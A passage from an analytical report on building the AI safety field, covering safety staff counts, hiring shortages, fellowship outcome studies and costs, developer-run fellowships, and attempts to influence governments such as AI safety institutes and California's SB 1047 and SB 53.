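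### Safety staff and capabilities staff

People who think safety is neglected usually compare it with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people work on capabilities. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the best available attempt at a comparison in March 2026. The companies declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety.

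That is about 3.4% of the workforce, or one safety worker for every 28 or 29 other employees. Those others presumably include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff as well as capabilities researchers, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers must be lower. Glass.ai also defined safety broadly, including security and the protection of users' mental health, and it counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software flaws for a reward.

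These counts also depend on how safety staff are defined. Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's 40, but Anthropic objected that even this figure "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. It said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three companies offered a better number. It is hard to give their objections much weight when they could easily have provided one, although a researcher who spends half her week testing a new model for deception is difficult to classify.

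Counting publications avoids the problem of job titles. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of safety work in what the companies publish, but warns that this share is a doubtful measure of their actual effort. A company can keep its most useful safety work secret, or publish many safety papers because they reveal little to competitors.

It is also unclear from growth rates whether safety research is falling behind capabilities research. A commenter on McAleese's analysis thought capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, partly because the annual number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. McAleese's figure for technical safety is lower, at 21%, but his method understates growth.

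Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how many safety researchers are enough. A reader asked Hilton whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000, but the estimate gave no basis for choosing. McAleese later suggested that a few thousand might be the minimum, by analogy with projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he put at about 3,000 researchers. He got the comparison figures from ChatGPT with web search. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the genome project had a fairly clear endpoint, while people in AI safety don't agree on theirs.

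### What employers say they lack

Surveys of employers address the funder's question more directly than headcounts do, because they concern the next hire. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations mainly complained of a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Even with money available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffered. Employers responded by hiring only people who needed very little supervision, and they relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. They had little use for ordinary academic references, because professors routinely describe their students as brilliant.

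BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same complaint from research, policy and communications teams. The teams wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks. Neither study found a general shortage of applicants.

Research managers are also hard to find. They keep projects on course and help researchers work together, and they needn't be outstanding researchers themselves. MATS had already reported this need in 2024 in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on 31 interviews. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff mostly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. If the many tiny groups on McAleese's list grow, more of them will presumably struggle to find managers.

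There is much less public evidence on policy jobs. Sam Clarke's 2023 survey found that non-profits, think tanks and AI companies all wanted governance researchers who could develop a valuable agenda, and that some company teams also wanted help putting policies into practice. It is still one of the most detailed public sources, though it was done before most governments had staff working on advanced AI. More recent evidence, much of it unpublished, suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policymaking.

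The MATS interviews help to explain why such people are scarce, although only a few of them covered governance. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a rule gets made. They could learn some of this from books, but not how to judge when to make a proposal or how to work with its opponents. MATS therefore recommends placing trainees directly in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. A programme can do that only if those offices will accept them, so training policy staff depends on already having some influence. Citizenship rules and security clearances further limit who can be hired, and a good adviser in Brussels can't easily move to a job in Washington.

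Philanthropy is also short of people. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. His former colleague Jake Mendel has written that when the funder isn't doing something, it is often because nobody has had time to think about it. More grantmakers would help both strategies, but good grantmakers need to know the field well, and employers want people with that knowledge as mentors and managers too. Foundations often hire junior people instead and let them learn on the job. Some advocates complain that this leaves people with little practical experience of politics deciding which political work to fund.

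Employers also struggle to hire senior operations staff, such as a head of operations who can set up payroll and recruitment for an organisation that is doubling in size. Applicants tend to be either committed juniors or experienced managers who don't much care about AI risk. In its announcement for an online event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact called generalists the field's biggest bottleneck and claimed that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants while other vacancies often attract only a few. BlueDot was promoting a session on how to enter such careers, which is a reason for some caution about its ranking. Still, an organisation without a head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise afford.

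Employers' statements have several weaknesses as evidence of scarcity. Nearly every employer in any industry would like experienced staff who need no supervision, and can say so without committing to anything. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how much employers have raised salaries to fill them would be more convincing. An organisation that can't find a head of operations may be paying too little to attract one from a large company. Interviews also miss organisations that were never founded because nobody was available to lead them.

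The studies are also small, and they probably draw on many of the same employers. One of the largest, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), is an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of interview impressions. MATS and BlueDot would find it awkward to conclude that the field has enough training programmes, though to their credit they report shortages that their standard courses don't fix. Other work assumes a shortage. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a lack of skilled researchers as background, but it asked its 53 respondents about research priorities, not hiring.

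Forecasts of hiring needs are weaker still. Managers told MATS that they expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it. John Teichman, who conducted the newer interviews, told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up.

### Why more juniors may not mean more research

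The mentor shortage matters for field-building because admitting more newcomers, the obvious remedy for a small field, can worsen the shortage for a while. Suppose a senior researcher has 30 hours a week for research and supervises two juniors. She spends 18 hours on her own project, which the juniors' work builds on, and 12 on supervision, six for each junior. Each junior produces as much as she would in 10 hours. Together, the three produce the equivalent of 18 + (2 × 10) = 38 hours of her work, compared with 30 if she worked alone.

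Her employer then hires two more juniors. Each of the four now gets three hours of supervision, spends longer on dead ends and produces only four hours of useful work. The total falls to 18 + (4 × 4) = 34 hours. A headcount would show growth from three people to five, although the team is doing less research than before.

If the employer can find a second senior researcher, each senior can supervise two juniors properly, and the total rises to 76 hours. The second senior adds 42 hours, more than she could produce alone, because she also makes two underused juniors productive. If she later left for a government post, the team would lose those 42 hours.

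These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how quickly the juniors' work suffers when they get less attention. Juniors who can work independently don't have this problem, which is why employers look so hard for them. The example also covers only a short period. Some of today's juniors will be mentors in a few years, and if nobody trains them now, the shortage will last longer. Fellowships can help by preparing people to need less supervision, but many fellowships use the same senior researchers as mentors.

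MATS found that internal headcount rules, rather than a shortage of mentors, limited hiring at some larger organisations. They had the capacity to supervise more staff but couldn't get permission to hire. Training more people or finding more mentors wouldn't help these organisations.

### Talent outside the field

A shortage within the field would matter less if many suitable people worked outside it. In *How much technical talent is there?*, funded by Coefficient Giving, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many work at consulting firms. They identified 403 firms that offered machine-learning services and had about 3.27 million employees in total. They classified LinkedIn profiles using keyword filters and language models, and combined the results in a statistical model. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% confidence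 interval from 252 to 3,165.

The estimated total is nearly twice the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's list, so the supply outside the field is significant, but it is a tiny share of 3.27 million employees. About four fifths of the total worked at 81 of the 403 firms, and the researchers found nobody who met their definition at 126 others. A funder would have to choose the firm carefully and, in a large firm, the department too.

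The estimate is fragile because the people it counts are so rare. When the researchers tested their classifier on 585 profiles that humans had rated, it correctly recognised 79% of the suitable people and correctly rejected 92.6% of the others. Wrongly accepting the remaining 7.4% would produce about 240,000 false positives among 3.27 million people, against fewer than 900 correct identifications if the true number were 1,121. The total therefore depends heavily on how the model corrects for such errors. Estimates can also be far too low where data are thin. When the researchers checked the method on Anthropic, they got nine research staff out of 2,000 employees, which they call implausible.

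A practical test provides firmer evidence, on a much smaller scale. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, many of them from outside the list of 403, and invited eight to a three-day trial. Each company had to extend a method for making an AI model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so that the method worked in stages, and build the result into an existing set of tests. Three companies scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one and three failed. Their prices ranged from nothing for the trial to $350 an hour. All eight had applied and passed a selection, so their success rate is weak evidence about consultancies in general, but the trial shows that a funder can buy some competent engineering without training anybody.

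Experienced people outside the field are also trying to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to move into it, and with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how large the group is. But if employers lack senior managers while senior managers are looking for a way in, some of the shortage may come from a failure to match them, which would be easier to fix than a lack of people.

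Hiring consultants doesn't remove the need for senior researchers. Even the highly competent firms in the study preferred to have what Schons and colleagues call a "vision holder", such as an experienced alignment researcher from outside the firm, to set the project's goals and direct the research. A funder who hires 10 engineers from a consultancy will still have to find that person first, probably among the few hundred people other employers are also trying to hire.

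## Follow-up studies of training programmes

Fellowships are now the usual way into technical AI safety research. Several programmes have followed up with their alumni, and about four in five alumni of the best-known fellowships work in the field. It is much harder to tell how many of them would be working in it without the fellowship.

### From application to job

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. On the track for experimental research, research skills counted for half the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS reduced the research score by up to 40% if the applicant's experience was far from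 the topics they had chosen. The top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 people got offers.

Mentors make the final choice of fellows at MATS because the programme can't run without them. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave this reason in a reply to Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist from outside the field. Kidd called the mentors, rather than the fellows, MATS's main client. They volunteer their time, and he said the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants.

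MATS fellows spend the programme on a research project, usually alongside seminars and talks. In summer 2023 they received $4,800 a month. MATS reports that 75% of the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension phase in spring 2024 published a paper, a forum post or a body of code.

A 2025 survey by MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if the last three answers are added together. The difference matters to funders because teaching someone to do research adds to what the field can do, while a fellowship that mainly improves a CV may just move its alumni ahead of other candidates for the same jobs.

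The number of research fellows in 2026 may be somewhat higher than the 2,000 mentioned earlier. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the evidence on hiring and estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. According to unpublished figures, many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A single year's fellows would still outnumber the technical workforce in McAleese's count by three or four to one. Even if some people complete two fellowships and others go back to university, existing organisations can't hire most of them. The success rates below come almost entirely from earlier and smaller cohorts, and there is no good reason to assume they will hold.

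### Where alumni work

MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. Its most detailed published evidence is a 2024 survey of its first four cohorts. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* makes a wider comparison, using LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* traced everyone accepted onto an introductory online course. ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps with a technical and a governance track, has also published an assessment.

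| Follow-up | People covered | Where the data came from | Share working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 72 of about 157 alumni | Questionnaire | 78% |
| Clay | 647 current and former fellows | LinkedIn, sorted with AI tools and personal judgement | About 80% |
| BlueDot Impact | 342 people accepted in 2022 | Online profiles and a questionnaire in January 2024 | 36% |
| ML4Good | 340 alumni | Questionnaire, with an estimate for people who didn't reply | About 55% |

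Only 46% of alumni answered the 2024 MATS survey, so non-response could change the result a great deal. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left the field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it.

Clay's method has a similar problem, since he could find only alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimates that his profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. MATS alone claimed 446 alumni when he had found 218. A reader suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

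The definition matters because many alumni have no employer. In the 2024 survey, MATS found that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, which means keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. The rest of the 61% seem to have been independent researchers (33%) and PhD students (22%), while 17% of the whole group had not found employment. Independent researchers may do excellent work, but they may also have to leave the field when a grant runs out. One respondent to the 2024 survey had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

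Some fellows go on to another fellowship. Clay found that 11% of his sample had done so, and that the share was 20% among those from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. This may be sensible, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three. But it means two programmes can report the same person as a success.

BlueDot's share is the lowest in the table, but that doesn't show its course is the least effective, because the share also depends on whom a programme admits. BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, and only 18 of them were already working on AI safety. A programme that takes one applicant in twenty can choose people who are nearly certain to enter the field, and will then have a high retention rate even if it teaches them nothing.

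### Who would have entered anyway

Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year to take a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, for a third of the pay. If a follow-up finds him working in AI safety in 2028, that won't show whether the fellowship added him to the field. He might have taken the Amazon job if Pivotal had rejected him. But he told the reporter that he wanted to reduce the risk to the world, and someone that determined might have found another fellowship instead.

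Programmes have mostly estimated what would have happened without them by asking participants. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. The survey also found that 30% would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most significant result, because people willing to do unpaid research are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme.

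The founders give more specific accounts. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Timaeus applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, and its founder thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. If either is right, a handful of alumni could account for much of what MATS achieves, and an average across the cohort would not show this. But founders may give too much credit to the place where they met their colleagues.

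BlueDot Impact compared what people wrote in their applications with what they were doing two years later. Of the 105 who had moved into AI safety, 85 had already wanted to, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. This is a stricter test than asking people to guess what they would have done otherwise, because applicants wrote down their plans before they knew how things would turn out. Still, plans change without a course, particularly in a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

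None of these studies has a comparison group. Thomas-Walters searched the published material of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship, and found no randomisation, matched controls or follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Kidd and a representative of ML4Good both replied to the audit, and neither named a study it had missed. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so better evidence may exist that outsiders can't examine.

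Thomas-Walters also points out that getting a person into a job adds to the field only if nobody equally good would have taken the job instead. If a fellow who would otherwise have become a banker beats an equally able candidate to a post at a safety organisation, the fellow's career has changed completely, but the organisation gets the same work done. To find out how often this happens, somebody would have to ask employers who their second choice was. The earlier evidence on hiring suggests that it happens more with junior researchers than with senior ones, who are much scarcer.

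### A study that could be done

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were barely admitted to a programme with those who were barely rejected. Near the cutoff the two groups should be about equally able and keen, so a difference in their careers eighteen months later would probably be due to the programme. The programmes already have applicants' scores and contact details, and much of the career information is on LinkedIn. She recommends getting applicants' consent, or at least documenting a legal basis for using their data.

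The comparison depends on small differences in score being mostly noise. Some evidence supports this. A senior researcher reviewed his ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that the two who did best had initially struck him as "somewhat above average" and "below average". A commenter who selects people for ML4Good partly disagreed. He accepted that the 15th and 16th candidates are much alike, but said that the best three in a group often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and that he had never seen anyone admitted near the bottom end up at the top. A study at the cutoff would not measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to the marginal ones.

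Sample size is a more practical obstacle. If half of the applicants just below the admissions cutoff end up in AI safety, compared with 70% of those just above it, a study needs about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the programme raises the share only from 50% to 60%, the study needs nearly 390 in each group. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, most of whom weren't near the cutoff, so a study would have to pool data from several programmes or years.

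MATS's new selection process also makes follow-up comparisons harder. Its clearest cutoff, at around 600th place, determines who may apply to mentors, but only about one in five of the people above it get in. Applicants just above the cutoff will therefore be only slightly more likely to have attended than those just below it. It would work better to compare the people each mentor accepted with those next on the waiting list.

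A commenter with a background in global health suggested going further and choosing one cohort by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd objected that worse matches would waste the time of scarce mentors, who would refuse to take fellows they hadn't chosen, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months. He thinks AI may reach human level in only a few years, which makes every cohort matter. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, though the delay seems tolerable for a programme that has been running since 2021. They don't apply to a study of past applicants, which changes nothing for mentors or fellows. ML4Good has said it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

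### The cost of an additional researcher

A training programme's cost per added researcher can be estimated by dividing the cost per place by the share of participants who end up in the field, then by the share of those who would not otherwise have entered it. BlueDot published enough to do this for its 2022 course. A place cost roughly £440, and 105 of the 342 people accepted (31%) moved into AI safety afterwards, which works out to about £1,430 for each person who did so. The table shows how the final estimate depends on the share of them who would not otherwise have entered the field.

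| Share who would not otherwise have entered | Additional people | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | £7,170 |
| 40% | 42 | £3,580 |
| 60% | 63 | £2,390 |
| 80% | 84 | £1,790 |

Using BlueDot's own estimate of 20 people, the share is 19% and the cost is about £7,500. If the course made the difference for only 15 of them, the cost is £10,000. That is still cheap compared with a year's salary, so the uncertainty hardly affects whether this course was worth running. But the £440 covers only the course. Some alumni will also have needed fellowships funded by other donors before they were hired. And if half of the jobs would otherwise have gone to equally good candidates, every figure in the last column doubles.

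ML4Good estimates that it spends about £9,000 for each additional full-time worker, which together with its other figures implies roughly £2,500 a place. The £9,000 figure relies on participants' own estimate that about half of the work they now do would not happen without the bootcamp. If the true share were 20%, the cost per additional worker would be £22,500. So ML4Good's figure looks close to BlueDot's mainly because the two organisations use very different standards for who counts as additional.

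For a full research fellowship, the share of participants who would not otherwise have entered the field matters much more. Business Today reports that Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week in the United States and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or around $125,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time. If 80% of such fellows stayed in AI safety, as MATS reports for its alumni, each additional researcher would cost about $200,000 if 80% of those who stayed would not otherwise have entered the field, and about $780,000 if only 20% would not have. At the higher price, a funder might do better to pay an experienced engineer to change careers. BlueDot Impact now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for that purpose.

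This calculation leaves out speed, which Kidd describes as MATS's main goal. Suppose the 85 people who already wanted to enter the field did so six months sooner (an invented figure) because of BlueDot's course. That would add about 42 years of work, slightly more than the 40 that 20 additional people would do in two years, though those 20 would contribute more if they stayed for a decade. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. How much those months are worth depends on how soon very capable AI arrives.

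### Staff for the companies building AI

Training an additional researcher might also do harm. Fellowships teach people how large models work and introduce them to staff at frontier developers, and graduates can use that knowledge and those contacts to get jobs making models more powerful. In 2023, Oliver Habryka explained why Lightcone was closing its shared offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. One of his worries was that the surrounding community had helped build up the companies racing to develop advanced AI.

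The data suggest that a small minority of alumni do capabilities work. In its 2024 survey, MATS put the share at 1.4%, or one person out of 72. Counting two more alumni who gave the same answer after the statistics cutoff raises the share to about 4%. Two of the three said they were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the initial large-scale training that gives a model most of its abilities. In Clay's data, about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier developers outside the explicitly labelled safety teams. Another set of MATS career data has eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, which would mean about 10% in capabilities if 80% are in safety. The true share for these earlier cohorts is probably in that range, though alumni who now train more powerful models may be reluctant to answer a safety programme's survey.

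Defenders of fellowships reply that each extra person adds more to safety research because it is a much smaller field than capabilities research. In an invented example, a programme sends 500 people into a field of 1,000 safety researchers and another 500 into a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers. Safety research grows by 50% and capabilities research by 5%. With eight alumni going into safety for every one who doesn't, the difference in growth is even larger.

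This is a fairly good argument, but it assumes that the balance between the two kinds of research is what matters. Someone who thinks safety needs a fixed number of years will care more about how fast capabilities advance, and could regret even a 5% increase. Critics, like everyone else, also have to consider what would have happened without the programme. If the two people on Anthropic's pretraining team would have been hired there without MATS, the programme did no harm by training them.

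Job titles don't show whether someone's work helps AI safety either. Kidd mentions serious disagreement over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has helped or hurt it. The technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model better behaved and much easier to sell. A follow-up study would probably count somebody who improves the technique as a safety researcher.

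### Fellowships run by developers

Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own fellowships. Anthropic's offers mentoring by its researchers and workspace in Berkeley and London. According to Business Today, more than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper or other public output, and between 25% and 50% got job offers from the company. Besides safety and security, the fellowship has tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance, for engineers who want to train and debug large models. A fellow who joins Anthropic therefore may not work on safety. Anthropic could show how many do by publishing the number of hires from each track and the teams they joined.

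OpenAI's first fellows started on 14 September 2026 and will finish in February 2027, so there are no results yet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, OpenAI staff mentor the fellows, who must each produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. They receive a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and publicly available services.

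Independent programmes struggle to find experienced mentors and pay for computing power. The companies employ many of the researchers who could be mentors, and they can easily afford the computing. Without access to internal systems, though, fellows can study only what a well-funded outsider could, so the companies provide money and supervision more than insight into how they work.

A company that runs a fellowship chooses who studies AI risk and which topics get a mentor, and it may also be the fellow's next employer. A fellow who finds an embarrassing flaw in the company's model two months before job offers go out has an obvious reason to be tactful. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either company has suppressed a fellow's results, and Anthropic says it wants publishable research. But those accounts would not show results that were never written up, and a fellow can avoid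 a sensitive topic without being asked to.

This partly applies to independent fellowships too, since MATS's most valued mentors have included safety researchers at the same companies. But a MATS fellow can choose a mentor from a university or a non-profit, and MATS doesn't need any one company's approval to continue. A funder who wants researchers willing to criticise developers could pay for mentors and computing outside those companies, though this would cost more per place and might lead to fewer jobs for fellows.

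## Attempts to influence governments

Nobody keeps a list of attempts to influence governments, whereas training programmes know who their alumni are. Groups publicise the meetings that produced results and have little reason to write up the rest, so most failures go unrecorded, except for very public ones such as lost elections. When a government does change a decision, several advocacy groups, a few companies and recent news may all have pushed it in the same direction. Case histories can therefore show who got access and what the government did next, but rarely that one post, memo or donation was decisive.

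### Posts in the AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes gave people from the field unusually direct access to government. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when the United States announced its own institute. The British institute's senior staff included Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and OpenAI. The American institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI.

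According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the British AI safety institute had about £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Both mainly evaluate models by giving them tasks to find out, for example, how much the models could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also help write technical standards and work with similar bodies abroad.

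Neither institute has regulatory power, so they can test unreleased models only if developers let them. The American institute got this access through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry that working so closely with industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

Testing has changed some company decisions, at least small ones. In September 2025 OpenAI said American government testers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. It is much harder to find a case in which a developer decided not to release a model because of a test result.

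Both governments changed their institutes' priorities in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, after the American institute's first director had left, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department wanted it to develop voluntary standards with industry, assess the AI systems of rival countries and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

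Still, the institutes outlasted Biden's executive order on AI. A team that can test models is useful even to a government with different priorities. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked developers to voluntarily let the government review advanced models before release, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. The British institute now also helps build the field through its Alignment Project, announced in July 2025, which funds research at universities and non-profits.

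People also took posts in the European Union's regulatory bodies. According to Transformer, AI safety advocates there championed parts of the AI Act, including a requirement for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Laws are harder to remove than executive orders, but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

### Placement fellowships

A placement fellowship lends a government office a specialist whose salary someone else pays. Congressional offices have small budgets and few staff with technical training, so many welcome the help. TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress since 2016 and covers technology policy in general. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, focuses on AI and other emerging technologies and also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks.

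In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for fellows in congressional offices and federal departments that were working on AI policy. Critics feared that the fellows would steer attention from harms AI was already causing to speculative catastrophes and to rules that might suit the leading developers. Horizon said that host offices choose their own fellows and direct their work.

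Outside funding for congressional expertise was not new. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and in December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the association's AI fellows in Senate offices. These precedents suggest that Open Philanthropy's funding was not unusual, but they don't address the concern that donors choose which subjects Congress gets free help with.

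The dispute was about access, and neither side showed that a fellow had changed the wording of a law. Outsiders would have had difficulty finding out, because congressional staff draft in their employer's name. A placement usually ends after a year or two, so its longer-term effect depends on whether the fellow stays in government and whether the office still listens to them.

The political damage may last longer. In the 2025 essay *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, traces most of the AI safety policy field to a few funders and sources of recruits, mainly leading universities in English-speaking countries. Leicht thinks this was sensible when few others took the subject seriously. But it produced organisations with similar views and methods, so an attack on one tends to hurt the rest. He mentions that Senator Ted Cruz had portrayed the British-based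 GovAI as a foreign agent. A new fellowship funded by the same donor would add people without making the field less vulnerable to that kind of attack.

### A lost primary and a vetoed bill

Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had advised people to take influential positions early, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. He campaigned mostly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with candidates. Rivals criticized the spending, and Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who won about twice as many votes. His campaign changed no policy. Seven months after the primary, prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud.

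A more successful attempt began in 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored the bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size even when they weren't used for anything risky.

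Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and new liability.

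SB 1047's contribution to SB 53 is disputable. Companies and legislators spent months arguing over the failed bill's specific clauses, and its veto led to the expert group. But Leicht thinks the bill backfired and damaged most AI safety organisations, including those that hadn't pushed for it. The bill could have both helped SB 53 and harmed these organisations. If California wanted only transparency, it might have passed a law requiring it without the fight over SB 1047, but nobody had proposed such a bill in 2024.

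New York has followed California with its own law for the largest developers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main author was Alex Bores, then a member of the state assembly. Whether either state's law survives depends partly on the federal government, since the Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI separately and members of Congress have considered overriding them.

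### Campaigns outside government

ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign a public statement, usually after a private briefing. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, including members of both Houses and of the devolved legislatures. The statement says that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would endanger national and global security. It calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

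Signing doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill or to voting against their party, and the statement doesn't specify what the regulation should contain. The signatories make up well under a tenth of the members of the two Houses. The count is therefore good evidence that ControlAI can get meetings and that a fair number of politicians will publicly associate themselves with the subject, but weak evidence of how they would vote. Britain still has no such law. If the government introduces one, ministers can use the list to look for support, and ControlAI will know which members to hold to their word.

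The field is divided over whether to go further and build a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues against it because a movement needs a stable demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of training computation, their demand would already be unworkable. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety has no such measure, so supporters would probably see a change of policy as a betrayal.

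Leicht also expects other causes to take over an AI safety movement. Few people would march about loss of control, he thinks, so organisers would recruit through concerns about jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Worse, visible organising could discredit existing support. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition, led by figures such as Steve Bannon, looked genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as bought.

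Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes the opposing case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026). McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. On this view, a small expert community can't match the industry's money unless it joins forces with workers, parents and other voters. Leicht fears that such allies would push extinction risk off the agenda. But every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll already ranked that risk last among its worries about AI, so it might never get onto the agenda without them.

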